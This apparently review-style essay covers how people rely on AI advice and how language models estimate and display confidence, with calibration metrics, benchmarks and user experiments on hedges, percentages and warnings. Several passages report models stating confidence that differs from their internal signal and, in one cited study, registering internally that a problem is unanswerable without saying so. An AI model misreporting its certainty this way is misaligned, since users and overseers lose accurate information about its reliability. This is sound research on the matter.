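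The mathematics also assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer afterwards. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a bank, which never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. A parent giving a child fever medicine may not find out whether the dose was right either, since a child can recover after a wrong dose.

### When a person and an AI together beat both

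A pair that is more accurate than either member alone shows complementarity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derived exact conditions for it. Assume a yes-or-no question, and assume that when the person and the AI agree, their shared answer stands. Only the disagreements can then make a difference, and the pair beats both members exactly when two things hold:

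- When the final answer sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
- When the final answer sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

Each correct override of the AI gains one answer compared with using the AI alone, and each mistaken override loses one. The same count applies when a person switches to the AI's answer, but the comparison is with the person working alone. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only the overrides need checking, because a pair that outperforms the AI also outperforms the person. Campagner and colleagues generalise this to people who sometimes reject an answer that both they and the AI had reached. The net gain from each kind of correction must then exceed the net loss from those rejections.

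Appropriate reliance does not guarantee complementarity. Suppose a user and an AI disagree 100 times and the AI is right in 90 of them. The user accepts 60 of the 90 correct recommendations and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones. Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures look decent, at 67% and 80%, but only 8 of the user's 38 overrides are right. The pair gets 68 of the disputed cases right, fewer than the 90 the AI would get alone.

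Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. Five studies used a simulated AI. In three studies, the clinician and AI together did better than either alone. The last two columns below show Schemmer and colleagues' measures, calculated here from the published counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Own errors corrected | Own right answers kept |
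|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

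In the four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who seem to have overridden it too freely. This explanation fits Campagner and colleagues' counts better than the "dominance trap" they suggest, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The clinicians kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but used right advice to correct only 16% to 41% of their errors. In the knee study, radiologists stood by their own answer against the AI 440 times, and the AI was right in 238 of those cases.

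The conditions are true by arithmetic, so the seven studies can't confirm them. The studies do show that the pairs lost their advantage in different places. A display for the knee radiologists would have to make them more willing to accept advice when the AI is right. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions gave up more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they would have needed a display that made them less willing to accept its advice in those cases.

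### What the models assume about users

Most of this theory covers yes-or-no questions. It also assumes that the user has an answer before seeing the AI's. Guo and colleagues make this an explicit condition, and Schemmer and colleagues need it to calculate either of their measures. The assumption is reasonable for a radiologist, but the parent asking about fever medicine has no initial answer. The parent therefore has no correct answer to keep, and no confidence level for the AI to align its own with.

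Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also assume that users' confidence comes in a few distinct levels and that users report it accurately. Someone who says "fairly sure" about everything gives the system no useful information. Their rational user reads every percentage, takes it at face value and aims for the best average result. Real users may be tired or in a hurry, like the medical students who overlooked dangerous prescriptions even though they had been warned that the alerts could be wrong.

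The models also treat the user's own accuracy as fixed. The learner in the 2026 paper gets better at knowing when to follow the AI, but their skill at the task never changes. If the user's accuracy on cases where she is unsure fell from 70% to 55% after two years of following advice, the best rule for those cases would be to accept all of the AI's advice, and doing so would count as success under the formulas.

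## Measurements of how well models know when they are wrong

Every rule for weighing an AI's confidence against one's own needs a confidence figure to start from, and an uncertainty display can be no better than the signal behind it. If a model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no colour scheme or wording will help a user tell them apart. Researchers can test this without any users. They collect a model's answers, record its confidence in each and check how often it was right. (A model that passes can still mislead people who know things it doesn't, or who misread the display.)

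### Four sources of a confidence figure

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often use p^(1/T) instead, where p is the answer's probability and T is its number of tokens. The calculation takes very little computation, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only signal that exists without anyone asking for it or interpreting it. But companies that sell access to closed models often withhold the probabilities. The probabilities also measure how likely a particular wording is, rather than how likely the fact is to be true. A model may divide its probability among "8 ml", "eight millilitres"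 and "give 8 ml", so that each looks doubtful even though the dose is the same.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes one run and works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is itself just generated text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that in practice models give only a handful of different values. The stated confidence also depends on the prompt. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding remarks such as praise or criticism to the prompt raised the stated confidence without bringing it any closer to the model's token probabilities.

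One can also ask the same question several times and see how often the same answer comes back. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot five times how much fever medicine to give. If all five replies say 8 ml, however they phrase it, the entropy is 0. If three say 8 ml and two say 4 ml, it is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67, and five different doses would give 1.61. This is the simplest version; Zhang and colleagues also accounted for each reply's probability. Five replies take about five times as much computation as one, and a second model must group them.

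Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 hard science questions ten times each. Its average agreement with itself was 94%, the highest of three Claude models, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with itself less and was right slightly more often. With only 48 questions, the difference in accuracy between the two models could easily be chance, but the gap between Opus 4.7's agreement and its accuracy is too large for that.

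The last method is to train a separate predictor, called a probe. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and learns from labelled examples which patterns go with right answers. It needs access to the model's internals and questions with known answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. It found that early in the model's reasoning, its probes added little across questions once difficulty was taken into account, although they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A warning that a question is hard is useful to a user, but it is weaker evidence that the model has detected an error in that particular answer.

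### Calibration error and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.20 among the 90% answers and zero among the 60% answers, so

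ECE = (100/200) × 0.20 + (100/200) × 0 = 0.10.

The result depends partly on where the bin edges fall, and it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help anyone find its mistakes. This model is right 130 times in 200, so marking every answer "65%" would reduce its ECE to zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same case to separate calibration from discrimination, which is whether a model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

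The standard score for discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. The 130 right and 70 wrong answers in the example make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 of them and the two are tied in 4,500, so the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250)/9,100, or 0.55. This signal is barely better than chance at picking out the wrong answers, even though its ECE of 0.10 seems respectable.

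Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. A designer who knows that answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time can show 70% instead, which works as long as the questions stay similar. But users still can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because all of them show the same number.

### How training changes the signal

A base model has learned only to predict text, and its probabilities are often well calibrated because good prediction requires probabilities that match real frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs over others.

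In preference training, the reward comes from a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer. One copy ended with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. Language models also stated high confidence more often after preference training than before it.

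Human raters may be partly responsible for models' overconfidence, though they don't seem to want bold claims. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters marked down hedging, and that emphatic wording was, if anything, slightly more common in the answers they rejected. The study's reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82. A model can therefore get more reward by leaving out hedges.

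That work is on older models. Developers now also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, and reward them only for being right. The reward doesn't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution, or a confident error from a hesitant one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised a small open model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model became more accurate, but it was also very confident in its wrong answers.

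Developers can try to improve calibration by changing the reward used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. The researchers proved that this reward favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated, and reported gains in both. However, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods of improving calibration made its model less accurate. If that holds for larger models, developers may have to give up some accuracy, which is what most tests measure, to get well-calibrated confidence.

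### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on public tests, so a test's scoring rule can shape a model that never trains on the test. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten influential tests. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average. The tenth may give "I don't know" a lower score than a passable answer with factual errors.

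"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

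| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two small OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is better on accuracy alone, but adding a point for each right answer and subtracting a point for each wrong one gives it about −56 per 100 questions, compared with about −5 for GPT-5-mini. When instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right, so its lower accuracy doesn't reflect less factual knowledge.

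Models can follow a scoring rule poorly even when they are told what it is. In February 2026 the researchers told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty for a wrong answer. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. It helped to have the model answer twice, compare its answers, and decline if they conflicted. When GPT-5 was given no rule, this check raised its score under a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.28. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

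The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the proposal is limited because users rarely state a threshold. A parent asking about fever medicine won't say how harmful a wrong dose would be, so the model has to estimate that as well as how likely its answer is to be right.

### Results on recent models

Models have improved a great deal in a year on one test that does penalise mistakes. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test in November, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on it. The model gets 79% right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. It therefore still gives a wrong answer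 in more than half of the cases where it doesn't give the right one.

Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate of such errors, giving a wrong answer instead of declining in only 4% of the cases they fail to get right. A model can also get a low rate by declining often, and one that declined every question would score 0%. The third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declined many questions.

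Models also need to hold back when a question can't be answered as posed, as when the parent doesn't say which bottle they have. *AbstentionBench* (2025) collects 20 sets of such questions and mixes them with answerable ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that the questions in thirteen parts of the benchmark leave out something the answer depends on. In mid-2025 larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training in step-by-step reasoning improved models' answers but made them worse at declining to answer. Those models are now old, but the result still shows that more capable models aren't automatically better at declining.

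Models vary widely in how well they estimate their confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required careful calculation, and others were close to unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105), though one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general. Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was one of the newest.

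A model can also be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol read values off charts, it stated an average confidence of 98% and was right 97% of the time. On harder questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, it still stated about 98% but was right only about 82% of the time. A user who had learned from the charts to trust "98%" would have trusted the document answers too much. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated on the documents, although it was underconfident on the charts, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. There were only 41 document questions, and some of Sánchez's conclusions depend on how the answers are marked.

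The gap was far larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate the chance for each. Removing unclear and already solved problems left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but after nearly three weeks of attempts it had solved nine (10.3%), which gives an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was worse than if it had estimated 50% for every problem.

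The model's ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not as reliable probabilities of success. The method probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because a model that picks the problems it rates highly will pick many that it has overrated. The AUROC is also uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them by related methods.

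A single confidence score is least helpful for a long answer, which may contain dozens of claims. A reply about fever medicine might name the right drug and interval between doses but get the dose wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore trains a model to break its answer into claims and give a confidence for each. Confidence seems to be a weaker signal at that level of detail. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), it separated right lines from wrong ones fairly well, but for individual facts many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A display that highlights doubtful words would need a reliable signal at this finer level.

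### Stated confidence and the internal signal

A model's stated confidence usually does not match its token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 for their stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for base models. Token probabilities are not a sure guide to correctness either, and in the instruction-trained models they were often close to 1.

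Probes suggest that some models have better information about their own accuracy than they report. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on a model that forecasts events, and recovered a well-calibrated confidence signal that the model's stated probabilities distorted. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the internal pattern that tracks accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that drives stated confidence. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that stated confidence followed the accuracy pattern, calibration error fell substantially. Reasoning models may have a similar problem with unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concluded that they register internally that a problem has no solution, but often don't say so.

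Probes on a model's activations do not always detect wrong answers well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 that the researchers got from calibrated confidence. Neither was accurate enough for a display to warn users reliably. Stated confidence may also reflect something other than accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

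Studies disagree about which signal is better, so a designer can't simply switch to token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the better signal can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical. The safest course is to test each signal on the task in question. Designers can try all four signals with open models, but with closed models they often have only the model's stated confidence and repeated answers.

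## Experiments on showing uncertainty to users

A reliable confidence signal doesn't help people who ignore or misread it. Researchers show people AI answers with a percentage, a label, coloured words, a hedge or a disclaimer, and record how their trust and decisions change. Most of these displays make people more cautious, but few make them more cautious about wrong answers than about right ones.

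### A confidence figure beside each prediction

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in data from a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. Next to each fact, they saw how many out of ten people who shared it earned more than that. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one.

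For each case, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence stated as a frequency, for example that the model is correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people. These figures closely matched the AI's actual accuracy.

Participants who didn't see the AI's confidence switched to the AI about equally often whether its confidence was low or high. Those who did see it switched much more often when it was above 80%. The same pattern appeared in a version where people who chose to use the AI had to hand over the case without seeing its prediction. Showing the AI's confidence calibrated people's trust but didn't make their final answers more accurate.

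The likely reason is that people had no better alternative to the AI's answer. They got 65% of cases right alone, while the AI got 75% and was more accurate than they were at every level of its own confidence. The questions were yes-or-no, so the AI was right in more than half of the disagreements at every level. Someone with no other information should therefore always follow the AI, and seeing a low confidence figure can only lead them to keep an answer that is less likely to be right. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so switching to its answer more often changed few answers.

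Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. In half of the experiment's eight versions, the researchers had tried to give people an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI and telling participants so, but this made no significant difference. With only nine people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

### Hedges in the answer itself

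A chatbot can also express doubt in its own sentences. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions, expecting that they wouldn't know the answers. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. One of these groups saw answers that never hedged, another saw some that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but…", and the third saw some that began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but…".

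People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis traced the gain in correct answers to people accepting fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This difference in significance is weaker evidence that the word "I" matters than it may seem, because one effect can be significant and another not even when they are nearly the same size.

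The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedge couldn't show people which answers were wrong. The hedges may have worked by leading people to check other sources, such as the links under each answer, or by making them think harder. If so, the benefit would depend on people having the time and means to check, and might shrink once they noticed that the hedges were random.

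Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested many phrases in a trivia task, where people could rely on the AI's answer or look it up for themselves:

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

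"I'm not sure" worked almost like a refusal to answer. A chatbot that used it whenever its answer was 70% likely to be right would lead people to disregard many correct answers. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same in ordinary speech but were 16 points apart. The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase, and some of that gap may be due to chance. The phrases were also simulated, and the effect may be smaller when a hedge comes with a real answer and a paragraph of reasons.

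### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's own confidence signal reaches the reader. The three models they used, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used as the measure of its confidence.

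The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the multiple-choice questions. The size of the overestimate would probably differ in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. Two of the models were therefore wrong about half the time, which readers had little reason to expect.

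A second set of experiments varied the confidence expressed in the model's answers (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). Stated confidence strongly affected readers' estimates in the intended direction, so people understood these phrases.

Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without making them better at spotting wrong answers. Readers trusted long explanations (about 65 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a bare answer with a confidence phrase. The average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers. The length of an answer may therefore partly offset the effect of a hedge at the top.

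Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that says it is unsure only when its token probabilities are low, by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that hedges may help readers when they follow the model's confidence, though no participant used such a chatbot throughout the experiment.

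In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Like the workers predicting incomes, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

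### Six designs on one chatbot screen

By far the largest of these experiments is in *When Should I Trust This?* by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Meta at the time. It covered 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each person looked at a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The screenshot had one of six designs:

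- no indicator;
- a small label under the answer giving high or low confidence, with a "Learn more" link;
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons for the answer's sources;
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree".

The question was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers were to water the plant daily and keep it in direct sunlight, to multiply force by mass instead of dividing, and to start the drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

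The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. The gap is about a sixth of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Even people who saw low confidence considered the answer more accurate than not, on average.

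In the same groups, the gap between right and wrong answers was just as small, with right answers also averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence indicator, which was unrelated to whether an answer was right, therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did. There was no sign that high confidence raised ratings more for right answers than for wrong ones.

These figures also give a rough idea of what a perfect indicator could achieve. If every right answer came with high confidence and every wrong one with low confidence, and the two effects added up, the ratings would be about 3.85 for right answers and 3.54 for wrong ones. The gap would be twice the original, but still only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

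Differences between the designs were also slight. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest with plain labels and lowest with percentages, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. A design often did no better or worse than no indicator. These comparisons average over high and low confidence, so they are a poor guide to which design to use. A design that raised trust in good answers and lowered it equally in bad ones would appear to have no effect.

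The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again how much they would trust the chatbot. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect, but correctness had a large one, with a difference of almost two standard deviations between the groups. This makes sense because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need a label that estimates it. In everyday use, people aren't told whether the answer is right, so the first ratings are closer to the conditions in which a display has to work.

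Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. It fell most after confident errors. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be safer, because a confident mistake breaks an expectation that the indicator created. However, part of the extra fall may be a return from a higher starting point, since high confidence had first raised people's opinion of the chatbot. Showing low confidence also seems to have done little to make people more forgiving, although people the researchers interviewed had expected to be more understanding.

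People trusted the drug answers least. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators worked less well on medical questions, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the indicators' effect did not differ significantly between topics. The study used only one question per topic. Every drug answer, with or without an indicator, ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional, and that advice may have caused some of the distrust.

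The experiment's main limitation is that participants were rating a screenshot. They made no decision and couldn't click on a source or ask a follow-up question. Someone who rates a drug answer 3.6 instead of 3.8 might take the same dose, or might be just doubtful enough to read the packet. Because participants had nothing at stake, they may also have paid less attention to the indicator than they would at home.

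### Disclaimers, coloured words and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured people's decisions. They gave 400 online workers two hard logic questions each from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, now an old model, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. Good and bad advice appeared about equally often.

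One group saw plain advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw it with words marked in red or pink where token probabilities indicated uncertainty. The fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the last step themselves.

The table below covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The rates of following bad advice are calculated from the published rates of resisting it. For the jars, people counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards the AI's number.

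| Advice | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

Overreliance on bad advice fell in every row below the first, though not every drop was statistically significant. On the logic questions, colouring uncertain words reduced it by 18 points, but people also followed good advice 14 points less often, a drop that could be chance. With the implied answer, people followed good and bad advice about the jars equally often, perhaps because many didn't bother to finish the sum. None of the designs made final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

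Only the disclaimer on the logic questions significantly improved the researchers' score for appropriate reliance. The score, which divides the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). A fixed sentence can't show which advice is bad, so it would have to work by making people read the argument more carefully. The improvement may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared this score with plain advice 12 times, counting three definitions of "following" for the jars, and one such result in 12 is not unusual. They also doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

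The coloured words also didn't get an entirely fair test. Token probabilities measure doubt about wording as well as facts, and nobody told participants how the system had chosen the colours. Bo and colleagues also prepared both right and wrong advice for every question, so the red words did not necessarily mark the wrong advice. The side effects should still concern designers. People who saw coloured words found the advice less accurate and less helpful, and on the logic questions their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice.

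### Warnings that go beyond "AI can make mistakes"

Most people who use a chatbot see a standing notice that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice an AI's false statements. It reports that general warnings like this notice have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it covers. In one experiment it cites, medical students took a chatbot's diagnostic advice just as readily with the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it.

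In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better than the standard notice, using 500 US adults. The comparison group saw only the standard notice. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad health answer and why it was bad. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, and some participants also read how the models' workings cause those risks. Everyone then went through the same five scripted health conversations with a chatbot.

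The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. No indicator in the screenshot experiment shifted trust nearly as much before the answer was revealed. Health-specific cards lowered trust further than general ones. Adding the explanation of how the models work had no clear effect. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but not for emotional companionship.

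The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues had also expected this effect. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants commented that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

The flat average concealed opposite changes in different groups. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who did worst on a two-question quiz about language models trusted them most and were surest that they knew when to rely on them. The cards reduced both trust and confidence in this group, and raised confidence only among people who had done well on the quiz. These exploratory analyses suggest that a warning can be most useful to the people it makes least comfortable, because people who are wrongly sure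 of their judgement should become less sure.

The experiment used a single question to measure participants' confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. It didn't test whether they relied on it in the right cases, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement improved. The cards were also far longer than anything a chatbot shows, and participants saw them only once, just before answering.

### Why trust can fall without better judgement

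A standing notice is the simplest case. Unless it makes people check answers more closely, it can only make them accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. This can still be worthwhile for people who trust a chatbot far too much. But the more accurate the chatbot is, the more correct answers people reject for each mistake they avoid.

A display that varies from answer to answer can do better, but current signals of uncertainty are imperfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROCs, which measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

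Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. Its interface flags 16 of the 25 wrong answers, but also 18 of the 75 right ones, which amounts to an AUROC of 0.70. More than half of the 34 flagged answers are then right. Whether the flags help depends on what the user does next:

| What the user does with the 34 flagged answers | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts them anyway | 75 |
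| Replaces them with their own, which are right half the time | 74 |
| Checks them and always finds the right answer | 91 |

Someone who replaces the flagged answers with guesses does slightly worse than if they had ignored the flags. Participants in the income and multiple-choice experiments were in much the same position, because they knew little that the AI didn't. The flags are valuable to someone who can check the answers, as long as checking 34 of them isn't too much trouble.

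People may also let doubt about one answer lower their trust in the whole system. Lowering their trust in a chatbot is easier than improving their decisions about individual answers. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. A person can stop after the first step. The review cites an experiment in which a warning focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the specific AI-generated false claims they saw.

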